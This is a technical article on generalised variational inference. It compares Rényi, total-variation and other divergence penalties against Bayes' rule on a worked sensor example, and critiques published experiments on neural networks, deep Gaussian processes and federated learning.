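Both averages are also taken over q. The bound holds even with a bad prior, but it can then be too loose to be useful. With 1,000 observations and ε = 0.05, if q fits the data well and has a KL divergence of 5 from the prior, its expected loss on new data is at most 0.08 above its loss on the observations. If the prior is so poor that a good fit requires a divergence of 500, this limit rises to 0.50.

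Choosing q to minimise the right-hand side is a special case of the Rule of Three, with a penalty based on the square root of the KL divergence. If all distributions are allowed, the solution is again a Gibbs posterior, with a multiplier on the loss that depends on the data. Knoblauch and colleagues point to other bounds that use different divergences and hold under weaker conditions, such as unbounded losses or dependent observations. They suggest these bounds could help an analyst choose a divergence.

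The theory is of little use when data are very scarce. With five observations, the margin is 0.67 even if q equals the prior, which makes the divergence zero. The guarantee also concerns average loss on new data, so it does not imply that 95 per cent intervals for θ contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. Bissiri and colleagues make the related objection that minimising an upper bound on the loss does not by itself justify treating the result as an updated belief.

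## How the choice of divergence changes the prior's pull

Unlike a reweighted KL term, another divergence can penalise a shifted posterior mean and a narrow posterior at different rates, so it might weaken the prior's pull and still leave the posterior with a reasonable spread. Knoblauch and colleagues mostly use the Rényi divergence for this purpose. More recent theory concerns bounded divergences, which cannot exceed a fixed number however far the posterior moves from the prior.

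### The Rényi divergence

Alfréd Rényi introduced his family of divergences in 1961. In the scaling that Knoblauch and colleagues use, the divergence of a distribution q from the prior p is

D_α(q ‖ p) = log E_q[(p(θ)/q(θ))^(1−α)] / (α(α − 1)),

where α is any positive number other than 1. If q equals p, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches KL(q ‖ p). As α approaches 0, it approaches KL(p ‖ q), which averages over the prior instead of over q.

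The same value of α can mean different things in different papers. Many papers define the Rényi divergence by dividing by α − 1 alone, as *Rényi's α-divergence variational Bayes for spike-and-slab high-dimensional linear regression* (2025) does. *Kullback-Leibler and Renyi divergences in reproducing kernel Hilbert space and Gaussian process* (2022) includes an extra factor, which it notes is missing from Rényi's original formula. A large α can even have opposite effects in different papers. In Li and Turner's *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* (2016), it makes the approximation settle on one peak of the exact posterior. In *Asymptotic Consistency of α-Rényi-Approximate Posteriors* (2019), which uses a different parametrisation, it makes the approximation capture more of the posterior's spread.

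### The pull depends on the posterior's width

Let q be a normal distribution with mean m and variance s, and let the prior be normal with mean 0 and variance t. The expectation in the formula is the integral of q^α p^(1−α). Apart from constants, minus the logarithm of this product is

α(θ − m)²/(2s) + (1 − α)θ²/(2t).

Completing the square in θ gives a quadratic around a new centre plus a remainder, α(1 − α)m²/(2v), where

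v = αt + (1 − α)s.

Integrating over θ removes the quadratic, and dividing by α(α − 1) turns the remainder into a penalty on the mean of m²/(2v). The full divergence is

D_α = m²/(2v) + [log v − (1 − α) log s − α log t] / (2α(1 − α)).

The KL penalty on the mean is m²/(2t), whatever the posterior's width. With α below 1, v is an average of the prior and posterior variances, so widening the posterior weakens the pull on its mean. With α above 1, v equals αt − (α − 1)s, so the pull weakens as the posterior narrows. (It must stay narrow enough to keep v positive, since otherwise the divergence is infinite.)

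The last term penalises narrow posteriors. As s approaches zero, the divergence grows like −log s/(2α), compared with −½ log s for KL, so it penalises narrowness more than KL does if α is below 1, and less if α is above 1.

### Five readings with a Rényi penalty

The engineer's five readings average 2, and her prior has variance 0.04. Setting the slope of her objective with respect to m to zero gives

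m = 10 / (5 + 1/v),

so the prior counts for 1/v readings where it counted for 25 under Bayes' rule. She then finds s numerically. The last column below gives the coverage of her 95 per cent intervals over repeated experiments with a true offset of 2.

| α | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Readings the prior counts for | Distance to the true offset, in posterior standard deviations | Coverage |
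|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.77 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 18.9 | 5.2 | 29% |
| 1 (Bayes) | 0.33 | 0.18 | 25 | 9.1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 13.8 | 17 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.32 | 0.03 | 2.6 | 22 | 1% |

With α = 0.5, the estimate moves towards the truth and the posterior widens. No power on the likelihood can do both. Knoblauch and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated linear regressions, and they write that such divergences often achieve both effects.

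The result is sensitive to both α and the scaling. Lowering α from 0.75 to 0.5 reduces the prior's weight from 19 readings to 3.4, because widening the posterior and moving its mean reinforce each other. If she divided by α − 1 alone, α = 0.5 would give 1.49 ± 0.73.

With α = 2, the mean is closer to the truth than under Bayes' rule, but the standard deviation is half as large and the truth is about 17 standard deviations away. This resembles likelihood tempering because, as Knoblauch and colleagues prove, the Rényi penalty for α above 1 is never smaller than KL divided by α, the penalty that corresponds to raising the likelihood to the power α. Their corresponding theorem for α below 1 is an identity that splits the objective into the standard one and the difference between the two divergences, so evidence for robustness there has to come from calculations and simulations.

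### Agreement, conflict and more data

If the prior is right, the engineer loses almost no precision by using the Rényi penalty. When her readings average 0, α = 0.5 gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.184, compared with 0.183 under Bayes' rule. Raising the prior to the power 1/25 gave higher coverage when the prior was wrong, but it weakened the prior even when the prior was right. With the Rényi penalty, the prior's influence weakens only when the data conflict with it, much as it would with a heavy-tailed prior.

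| Average of five readings | Bayes | Rényi, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ± 0.18 | 0 ± 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 0.18 ± 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 ± 0.18 | 0.50 ± 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 ± 0.18 | 1.19 ± 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.50 ± 0.18 | 2.28 ± 1.10 |

Like the mixture prior, the Rényi posterior hardly responds to a moderate conflict such as an average of 1. If the true offset is 0.8, the 95 per cent intervals with α = 0.5 contain it only 14 per cent of the time.

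The Rényi posterior's spread is also hard to interpret. Five readings with a flat prior give a posterior standard deviation of 0.45, and the prior's standard deviation is 0.2, but the Rényi posterior is wider than either when the readings average 2. Widening it reduces the penalty on the mean by more than it raises the other terms in the objective. If the readings averaged 20, the posterior would be 19.4 ± 3.5, although five readings with noise variance 1 determine the offset far more precisely.

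This excess persists even with many more readings. With 100 readings averaging 2, the posterior is 1.85 ± 0.46, when the readings alone justify ± 0.10. With 1,000, it is 1.96 ± 0.22, when they justify ± 0.03. As the number of readings n grows, the prior's centre stops mattering, and the penalty on narrow posteriors alone determines the variance, which approaches 1/(αn) instead of the correct 1/n. The 95 per cent intervals then have 99 per cent coverage for α = 0.5 and 83 per cent for α = 2. In this limit, any fixed α other than 1 leaves the spread wrong by a constant factor that more readings do not reduce, even though the likelihood is correct.

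An α below 1 can strengthen the pull of a wide prior, because v exceeds t only if the posterior is wider than the prior. If the engineer's prior has a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule gives 1.67 ± 0.41, while α = 0.5 gives 1.55 ± 0.61, an estimate further from the truth. A Rényi penalty with α below 1 is most useful against a prior that is both misplaced and narrow.

Some divergences tie the posterior more closely to the prior than KL does. *Non-exponentially weighted aggregation* (2020) derives explicit posteriors for several of them. With the chi-squared divergence, the prior density at each θ is multiplied by a factor that falls linearly as the loss rises and is zero beyond a threshold. With KL the factor falls exponentially, so it can favour a well-fitting value far more strongly. For the engineer, the chi-squared posterior is 0.16 ± 0.15, half as far from the prior's centre as the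 Bayes posterior.

### Penalties with a ceiling

The Rényi penalty grows without limit as the overlap between prior and posterior vanishes, so a bad enough prior can heavily penalise any given posterior. A bounded divergence limits the penalty however bad the prior is. The simplest example is the total variation distance, which is at most 1 because it measures the fraction of probability that must move to turn the prior into the posterior. The squared Hellinger distance is also at most 1, and the Le Cam divergence is at most 2.

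A bounded penalty even allows the posterior to reach values that the prior rules out. In the earlier example of a prior spread evenly between −1 and 1, no amount of data could move the Bayes posterior past 1. The total variation penalty for placing the whole posterior at 2 is at most 1, and with five readings averaging 2, the improvement in fit easily outweighs it.

Mildner and colleagues build a theory on this property. They call a posterior asymptotically robust to prior misspecification, with respect to a set of priors, if it is consistent for every prior in the set. With a divergence like total variation, the set can contain all priors. They write the GVI objective as

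n × (average loss under q) + D(q ‖ p)/β,

where β is a learning rate and the divergence D never exceeds M.

Their central result holds at any sample size and has a short proof. A point mass at the best-fitting parameter value has the lowest possible average loss, L_min, and pays a penalty of at most M/β, so its objective is at most nL_min + M/β. The GVI posterior minimises the objective, so it cannot do worse. Its own penalty is not negative, and therefore

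average loss under the posterior ≤ L_min + M/(nβ).

This bound does not depend on the prior. In the engineer's case, the average loss at θ exceeds its minimum by (θ − 2)²/2, so with total variation, β = 1 and five readings, the posterior's root mean square distance from 2 is at most √(2/5), or about 0.63.

### How fast, and under what conditions

The bound gives a rate of convergence. Consider the parameter values whose loss exceeds the minimum by more than a margin ε. If the posterior gives them probability π, the average loss exceeds the minimum by at least πε, so π is at most M/(nβε). Mildner and colleagues let ε shrink as data accumulate. As long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/n, π goes to zero for every prior.

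The rate "just slower than 1/n" is for the loss. Because the sensor's loss is quadratic, the distance in θ shrinks just more slowly than 1/√n, the rate at which the width of an ordinary posterior shrinks. Unlike with Bayes' rule, no prior can delay or prevent convergence.

An earlier theorem by Knoblauch (2019), in *Frequentist Consistency of Generalized Variational Inference*, covers unbounded divergences, including Rényi's. It requires a finite-dimensional parameter, a finite divergence between the prior and every member of the variational family, and a finite expected loss under the prior. The engineer's prior meets these conditions. However, the theorem gives no rate, and Mildner and colleagues list rates for unbounded divergences as an open problem.

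Their own theorems require several conditions besides the ceiling. The loss must be bounded below and must grow without bound as θ moves away in any direction. For each θ, the average loss must converge as data accumulate, and values of θ outside the shrinking margin must keep fitting measurably worse than the best one. The permitted distributions must include point masses or come arbitrarily close to them, as normal distributions do when their variance shrinks to zero. The observations may be dependent, and the model may be wrong, in which case the posterior converges to the values with the lowest limiting loss.

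The sensor meets these conditions, but overparameterised models generally do not. In a linear regression with more weights than examples, the loss does not grow as the weights move in directions that the data leave unconstrained. A neural network has the same problem if a hidden unit has outgoing weights of zero, since its incoming weights can then grow without changing the loss. Restricting the weights to a bounded region removes the need for the loss to grow, but many settings of the weights would still fit equally well.

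The total variation distance does not distinguish among those settings, because it measures how much probability has moved but not how far. It gives the same penalty to a weight vector near the prior's centre as to one a thousand units away that fits equally well. Under Bayes' rule, the prior determines which of the two has the higher posterior density, and this is often its main role in a large model.

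### The Diaconis–Freedman example again

Mildner and colleagues apply their theory to the example in which the Bayes estimate of a distribution's centre swings forever between two wrong values. They keep the same prior, use the average negative log likelihood as the loss, and allow all distributions as posteriors. Under their proposition, the posterior then converges to the true centre for any suitable bounded divergence.

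The proof wrongly assumes that the average negative log likelihood is never below zero. It can be negative because a probability density can exceed one. The model allows any symmetric error distribution, so for any candidate centre the analyst can construct an error density with tall, narrow spikes at each observation's distance from that centre, on both sides of zero. Narrowing the spikes raises the likelihood without limit. Every centre can therefore fit the data arbitrarily well, and a penalty that never exceeds M cannot outweigh the gain in fit.

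The conclusion might survive if the model excluded such densities, for example by limiting how steeply they can rise and fall, but that limit would act partly as a prior. The original prior failed because of its shape, and a penalty weak enough to remove the effect of that shape also removes the prior's useful preference for smoother explanations.

### What a bounded penalty does with five readings

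With the total variation penalty, the exact posterior is easy to derive if all distributions are allowed. Let λ be the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β in the notation above. Starting from the prior, moving a small amount of probability δ from a value θ to the best-fitting value adds λδ to the penalty term and reduces the expected loss by δ times the difference in summed loss between the two values. The move therefore lowers the objective exactly when that difference exceeds λ. The posterior keeps the prior wherever the summed loss is within λ of its minimum, and puts the remaining probability on the single best-fitting value.

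For the engineer, the summed loss at θ exceeds its minimum by 2.5(θ − 2)². With λ = 1, her posterior keeps the prior density only between 1.37 and 2.63. That range has a prior probability of about 4 in a trillion, so almost all the posterior probability is at exactly 2.

| λ | Range where the prior survives | Probability the prior gives that range | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 to 2.63 | 4 in a trillion | 2.00 |
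| 5 | 0.59 to 3.41 | 0.2% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0 to 4 | 50% | 1.08 |
| 15 | −0.45 to 4.45 | 99% | 0.03 |

The estimate at λ = 1 is excellent here because the readings happened to average exactly the true offset. Over repeated experiments the average typically misses the true offset by 0.45, but the posterior has no spread, so its intervals have zero coverage. Raising λ does not produce a sensible spread. At λ = 10, half the probability is at exactly 2, and the other half comes from part of the original prior, mostly below 0.4. By λ = 15 the posterior is almost the prior again.

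The penalty also works poorly when the prior is good. If the readings average 0, the engineer keeps the part of the prior between −0.63 and 0.63, which is nearly all of it. Her posterior is 0 ± 0.20, the same as if she had taken no readings.

The posterior collapses because total variation is bounded, whereas the KL and Rényi penalties grow without limit as the posterior narrows. Under total variation, a very narrow posterior already has nearly the maximum penalty, so narrowing it further adds almost nothing to the penalty and improves the fit. Knoblauch and colleagues saw the same problem in 2019 with what they call the α-divergence, a bounded relative of the Rényi divergence that uses the same expectation without the logarithm. For α between 0 and 1, it cannot exceed 1/(α(1 − α)), which is 4 at α = 0.5. In a correctly specified regression with 25 observations, the posterior at α = 0.5 looked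 the same as a point mass at the maximum likelihood estimate. They present this as a warning to study a divergence's properties before choosing it.

### A penalty that grows with the data

To remedy overconcentration, Mildner and colleagues suggest multiplying the total variation distance by M√n for some sufficiently large constant M. The penalty then grows as data accumulate, but more slowly than the summed loss, so the theorems still apply. They expect this to keep the posterior from concentrating too closely around the data when the prior is not severely misspecified.

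For the sensor, it means setting λ = M√n, and the posterior then keeps the prior only within √(2M)/n^(1/4) of the sample mean. With M = 1 and five readings averaging 2, that distance is 0.95, which excludes practically all of the prior, so the posterior is again a point mass. With M = 5, the posterior keeps 72 per cent of the prior's mass and puts the other 28 per cent on exactly 2. With the same M and 100 readings averaging 2, the range shrinks to between 1 and 3, and the posterior is a point mass again.

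If the prior is right, the scaled penalty prevents a collapse, but the posterior makes little use of the data. Suppose M = 1 and 100 readings average 0. The engineer keeps 97 per cent of the prior, so her standard deviation remains close to 0.2, although the readings alone would give 0.10. With 10,000 readings averaging 0, about half the posterior's mass is the part of the prior within 0.14 of zero, and the rest is at exactly 0. Neither part resembles the correct posterior, whose standard deviation is 0.01.

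The guarantee is also weaker, because replacing M with M√n makes the bound on the excess loss M/(β√n). The margin must therefore shrink more slowly than 1/√n, whereas before it only had to shrink more slowly than 1/n. The corresponding distance in θ shrinks more slowly than 1/n^(1/4).

### Consistent under every prior, calibrated under none

Mildner and colleagues define robustness by where the posterior ends up as data accumulate. A rule that ignores the prior and puts all probability on the best-fitting value meets this definition whenever that value converges to the right one. But its coverage for a continuous parameter is zero at every sample size. A method can therefore be consistent under every prior without being calibrated under any of them.

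The finite-sample bound has the same limitation. It restricts how far from the best fit the posterior can spread, but sets no minimum spread. In models with many parameters it can force the posterior to be overconfident. Suppose the engineer takes five readings from each of 100 sensors, and a nearly flat prior would give each offset the correct posterior variance of 1/5. Under that posterior, the summed loss exceeds its minimum by an average of 2.5 × 1/5 = ½ per sensor, or 50 in all. A total variation penalty with β = 1 allows an excess of at most 1. The average posterior variance can then be at most a fiftieth of the correct one, so the typical standard deviation is at most a seventh of what it should be, under any prior. Multiplying the penalty by 50 would raise this limit, but the bound still wouldn't require the posterior to be any wider.

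Mildner and colleagues leave the uncertainty that GVI gives from a finite number of observations to future research, and they do not claim that it is calibrated. For an analyst with scarce data, whether it is calibrated matters most. The Rényi penalty with α = 0.5 achieves 73 per cent coverage on the engineer's problem, better than any bounded penalty considered here, but it has no guarantee that holds for every prior and gives the wrong spread in large samples.

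## Experiments with generalised variational inference

The sensor example has only one unknown, and the calculations assume that we know the true value of that unknown. Researchers have also tried GVI on mixture models, regressions, neural networks and deep Gaussian processes. A Rényi penalty with α = 0.5 did well in simulations with a bad prior, but it did worse than every other setting in neural networks.

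### Simulations with a bad prior

Knoblauch and colleagues tested a Bayesian mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several normal clusters, on 50 simulated observations. The number of dimensions varied between runs. They fitted the model with a prior that suited the true parameter values and with one that did not, using both standard variational inference and GVI at α = 0.5. They judged that GVI's uncertainty was appropriate under both priors, while the standard method's was inappropriate under the bad one.

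This experiment comes closer than any other GVI experiment discussed here to testing scarce data with a deliberately wrong prior, but it does not measure coverage. It compares the average error over all parameters with one posterior standard deviation. If nine of ten parameters are off by half a standard deviation and the other is off by five, the average error is 0.95 standard deviations, which looks fine even though the posterior has badly missed one parameter in ten.

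They also moved the prior's centre in linear regressions. In one set of runs, they simulated 25 observations with two inputs whose correlation was 0.9, true coefficients of 2 and 3, and a noise variance of 4. Each penalty reduces to KL when its parameter equals 1. With α below 1, the posterior depended much less on a badly placed prior than the standard posterior did, but it was somewhat wider when the prior was good. The table summarises the results as they describe them.

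| Penalty | Parameter below 1 | Parameter above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL ÷ w | Wider posterior, more sensitive to the prior | Less sensitive, but much narrower |
| Rényi | Wider and less sensitive | Narrower and more sensitive |
| β-divergence | Extremely sensitive | Hardly affected by the prior |
| γ-divergence | Similar to KL ÷ w | Less sensitive than KL ÷ w |

The β-divergence and the γ-divergence are two other families that include the KL divergence as a limit. With the β-divergence at β = 0.75, for two of the four priors, the posterior stayed so close to the prior that it had almost no density at the best-fitting value.

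These regressions also used a mean-field family, which may explain part of the benefit of α below 1. With a weak prior, the exact posterior standard deviation of each coefficient would be about √(4/(25 × 0.19)), or 0.92, because the data cannot easily separate the effects of two correlated inputs. The mean-field approximation ignores the correlation and gives √(4/25), or 0.40. Widening the approximate posterior is therefore an improvement here even if the prior is good.

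### Neural network regressions

For neural networks, Knoblauch and colleagues changed only the divergence. They used networks with one hidden layer of 50 units, independent standard normal priors on the weights and a mean-field normal family. They took standard regression benchmarks and split each at random 50 times, into 90 per cent for training and 10 per cent for testing. They measured the root mean square error and NLL of the forecasts on the test data.

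Some of these data sets are small for such a network. The Boston house prices data set has 506 rows and 13 inputs, so a network of this size has about 750 weights to fit to 455 training examples.

Raising α above 1 improved both measures on most of the data sets. The improvement levelled off and then reversed as α grew, which they describe as a banana-shaped curve. The only setting below 1, α = 0.5, gave the worst forecasts. They conclude that ignoring more of a poor prior helps, but shrinking the posterior almost to a point goes too far.

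The pattern was weaker on three further data sets. On the wine data, the best α was about 1 and the methods were hard to tell apart. On simulated robot-arm data, the best forecasts came from methods like Li and Turner's, which use another divergence to approximate the exact posterior. The same methods did very badly on data from a ship's propulsion system.

The experiments used the same prior in every run and did not vary the size of any training set. They therefore show how forecasts respond to α under one default prior, but not whether a larger α helps because the prior is bad. They also did not include a network with a reweighted KL term. Since the Rényi penalty with α above 1 acts much like a reweighted KL term on the sensor, the gains may be no larger than those from ordinary tempering.

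### Why the two sets of results disagree

The simulations test the parameter posterior, whereas the network experiments test only forecasts. As with likelihood tempering, a posterior can be much too narrow and still give good forecasts. The two settings compare as follows for the engineer's sensor, with five readings averaging 2.

| α | Posterior for the offset | Expected log score of a forecast, compared with the truth | Coverage of 95% intervals for the offset |
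|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 ± 0.74 | 0.25 worse | 73% |
| 10 | 1.32 ± 0.03 | 0.23 worse | 1% |

Forecasts are slightly better with α = 10, because its posterior mean is closer to 2 and noise hides the width of the posterior. The value α = 10 also did best for the networks, which were judged by their forecasts.

The priors are also wrong in different ways. The engineer's prior mainly misplaces her estimate, which reducing the prior's influence can correct. The cold posterior effect suggests that a network's prior mainly spreads the weights too widely, and setting α = 0.5 spreads them further.

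Fitting the noise variance makes this worse. Knoblauch and colleagues chose the noise variance σ² by minimising the same objective. The best value is the squared error averaged over the posterior, which equals the squared error of the average network plus the variance of the networks' outputs. The forecast then adds the variance of the outputs again:

forecast variance = squared error + 2 × variance of the outputs.

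If the squared error is 1 and the outputs have variance 0.5, the fitted σ² is 1.5 and the forecast variance is 2. If the outputs have variance 0.1, the forecast variance is only 1.2. A wide posterior over the weights therefore increases the forecast variance twice, once directly and once through σ². Methods like Li and Turner's also had wide posteriors over the weights, but their fitted noise variances were very small, so their forecasts were often narrower than those of standard variational inference.

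The excess uncertainty that mean-field families can cause in wide networks may contribute as well, and a larger α would reduce it.

Knoblauch and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of α above 1. When discussing networks, they say that it ignores more of the prior, but in their appendix on linear regression they call it more sensitive to the prior than KL. The formula for normal distributions supports the first account for the estimate, since raising α weakens the prior's pull on the mean whenever the posterior is narrower than the prior. But raising α also narrows the posterior around that estimate.

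### Deep Gaussian processes

Knoblauch and colleagues expected a new divergence to help less in deep Gaussian processes, because training tunes the prior to fit the data. It adjusts settings in each layer's prior that control how quickly the layer's functions vary. A tuned prior should conflict with the data less than a standard normal prior on network weights.

They tested this in three-layer models, replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence with α = 0.5 in the last layer only. The change generally had little effect or made the forecasts worse. They tried no other value of α, so we can conclude little about the Rényi family as a whole.

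Reweighting the KL term had a clearer effect. With the usual log loss, halving the term improved both measures on every data set, and doubling it made both worse. They take this as a sign that the prior is probably still wrong after tuning, although their main text calls it well specified. But the posterior may have been too spread out for some other reason, in which case halving the KL term would also help, because it narrows the posterior.

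Changing the loss helped much more. They replaced the log loss with one based on the γ-divergence, which limits the influence of observations that fit badly, and kept KL as the penalty. Over 50 random splits, the forecasts improved substantially on the data sets they selected, using two settings close to the log loss, γ = 1.01 and γ = 1.05. Adding layers generally improved the forecasts under the new loss but worsened them under the log loss. A similar robust loss also helped their ordinary networks, where combining it with KL gave the smallest root mean square error on all four data sets they tried. By NLL, adding a Rényi penalty to the robust loss helped on the Boston and concrete data but hurt on the yacht data.

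### Data spread over many holders

*Federated Generalised Variational Inference* (Mildner, Hamelijnck and colleagues, 2025) applies GVI to federated learning, in which several data holders, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Hospitals might do this with patient records.

A central server starts with the prior as its posterior and sends it to every client. Each client divides out its own earlier contribution, which leaves a distribution called the cavity. The client then minimises a loss on its own data plus a divergence from the cavity, and sends the server the resulting change. The server adds up the changes, computes a new posterior and sends it out. If every client uses KL and the negative log likelihood, the method reduces to an earlier one, partitioned variational inference.

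In their main experiment, they gave 10 per cent of the MNIST training digits wrong labels but left the test labels clean. They split the training images among 3 or 10 clients and trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over five random splits.

| Method | 10 clients | 3 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioned variational inference | 95.56 | 96.68 |
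| Rényi divergence only | 96.36 | 97.13 |
| Robust loss only | 97.06 | 98.04 |
| Robust loss and Rényi divergence | 97.50 | 98.13 |
| Federated averaging, which gives no posterior | 96.64 | 96.34 |

The robust loss accounts for most of the gain. With 10 clients, the loss alone adds 1.5 points and the divergence alone adds 0.8. Adding the divergence to the robust loss gives a further 0.44 points with 10 clients and 0.09 with 3, and the gain with 3 clients is about as large as the standard deviation between runs (0.07 to 0.08).

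The robust loss is (1 − p^δ)/δ, where p is the probability given to the recorded label and δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the loss is at most 2, even for a label to which the network gives almost no probability. The negative log likelihood of such a label can grow without limit. The robust loss unsurprisingly does well, because wrong labels are a fault in the likelihood.

The gain from the divergence is weak evidence that it helps with bad priors, because after the first round the cavity contains what the other clients have learned as well as the original prior. A penalty that lets a client move further from the cavity therefore also discounts the other clients' data. In the two other experiments for which Mildner and colleagues state α, they used 1.5 and 2.5, which are in the range that narrows the posterior.

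Mildner and colleagues also claim calibrated uncertainty. In the MNIST experiment, they support this by plotting negative log-likelihood, which improves when accuracy does and so cannot isolate calibration. In the preprint's abstract, they call their method provably robust to misspecified priors and likelihoods, but in the version published at ICML they claim a proof only for the likelihood. Their theorem bounds the effect of a single outlier on the posterior and assumes a KL penalty, reweighted at the clients.

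They also tested their method on Covertype, a data set for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land, with two clients and no added label errors. The non-robust methods eventually reached similar accuracy to one another, and theirs was more accurate. They attribute this to their loss giving less weight to examples that probably do not belong to their recorded class.

### Penalties on functions

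*Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic, 2022) applies GVI to functions instead of weights. It combines Gaussian distributions over functions with the predictive power of deep networks, and uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. This distance can remain finite when the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is infinite. Because the approach changes both the kind of prior and the divergence, better results would not show which change was responsible.

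The squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If the engineer used this as her penalty, her posterior would be 1.43 ± 0.06. The estimate is better than the one from Bayes' rule, but the posterior is far too narrow, because the penalty stays finite even when the posterior shrinks to a point.

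The result also depends on her units. If she recorded the offset in tenths of a unit, every squared distance would be 100 times as large while the loss stayed the same. Her posterior, converted back to the original units, would be 0.05 ± 0.20, which is almost the same as the prior. A user of the Wasserstein distance therefore has to choose a scale as well as a divergence, whereas KL and the Rényi divergence do not depend on units.

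### Varying the sample size

In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) ran an experiment with different sample sizes, though with a wrong likelihood rather than a wrong prior. They fitted a straight line by ordinary Bayes to 15, 50 and 250 noisy points from a sine curve. As the sample grew, the posterior tightened around a line that did not describe the data. They argue that generalised Bayesian methods do not necessarily prevent this either, because their objective does not directly penalise poor predictive uncertainty.

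They therefore study a loss that scores the forecast after averaging over the posterior, whereas GVI averages the losses of individual parameter values. Under this loss, a wide posterior can achieve a lower loss if no single parameter value fits. The new loss does not help much against a bad prior when the penalty is still KL. If the engineer scored her averaged forecast on each reading, and her readings scattered as the model predicts, her posterior would be 0.31 ± 0.27. The true offset would still be more than 6 standard deviations away.

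### Choosing α from few data

Knoblauch and colleagues plot the test results for every α they tried, so a reader can identify the best value only from the test data. Their 50 random splits also reuse the same rows, with each row appearing in about five test sets, so the differences between methods are less certain than they would be with 50 independent tests. In their MNIST table, Mildner and colleagues report each method's best test accuracy over all rounds of communication, which makes every figure somewhat optimistic.

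An analyst with one small data set has to choose α without such help. Minimising the GVI objective over α does not work, because the Rényi penalty on any posterior narrower than the prior falls towards zero as α grows. A larger α can therefore always lower the objective, and the posterior collapses onto the best fit. Knoblauch and colleagues warn that tuning the γ in their robust loss by the objective fails in a similar way, pushing γ either to 1 or towards infinity. They suggest γ = 1.01 as a reasonable default and leave the choice of other settings open.

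The engineer cannot choose α by holding out some observations either. The expected log scores for α = 0.5 and α = 10 differ by about 0.02 per reading, but over five new readings the average difference has a standard deviation of about 0.13 from noise alone. She could not tell the two settings apart by their forecasts, although their intervals for the offset have very different coverage.

A better method is to choose α by simulation before seeing the data. The engineer could list the offsets she wants to guard against, simulate five readings at each one many times, and pick the α whose intervals contain the true value often enough. For an offset of 2, she would choose α = 0.25 over 0.5. But she has to estimate how far off a damaged sensor might be, and she could put that information into her prior instead.

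### GVI against a robust prior

None of the GVI network comparisons above includes a prior designed to lose influence when the data conflict with it. In the regressions, all the variational methods used the same normal prior. The sensor example allows a direct comparison of GVI with the mixture prior, which adds a wide component to the data sheet's distribution.

| Method | Coverage, true offset 2 | Coverage, true offset 0.8 | Posterior standard deviation when readings average 0 |
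|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, original prior | 0% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Rényi penalty, α = 0.5 | 73% | 14% | 0.18 |
| Mixture prior, 10% on the wide part | 91% | 58% | 0.19 |
| Mixture prior, 0.1% on the wide part | 68% | 5% | 0.18 |

The mixture with 10 per cent of its weight on the wide part does better than the Rényi penalty at both offsets and has almost no downside when the data sheet is right. It also gives the correct spread as data accumulate. With 100 readings averaging 2, its posterior is 2.00 ± 0.10, compared with 1.85 ± 0.46 for the Rényi penalty. But if the engineer thinks the chance of damage is only one in a thousand, the mixture does slightly worse than the Rényi penalty at both offsets.

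For a problem like the sensor, a mixture prior that takes a few minutes to write down does better than GVI if the analyst gives damage a reasonable probability. The case for GVI is strongest when the model's parameters have no meaning, because nobody could then write such a mixture with any confidence. An experiment to test GVI in that setting would train networks on small subsets of a data set, with priors deliberately worsened in known ways, and compare GVI with reweighting the KL term and with using a heavy-tailed prior. It would fix α in advance and measure how often the predictive intervals contain the outcome, including for inputs unlike the training data.
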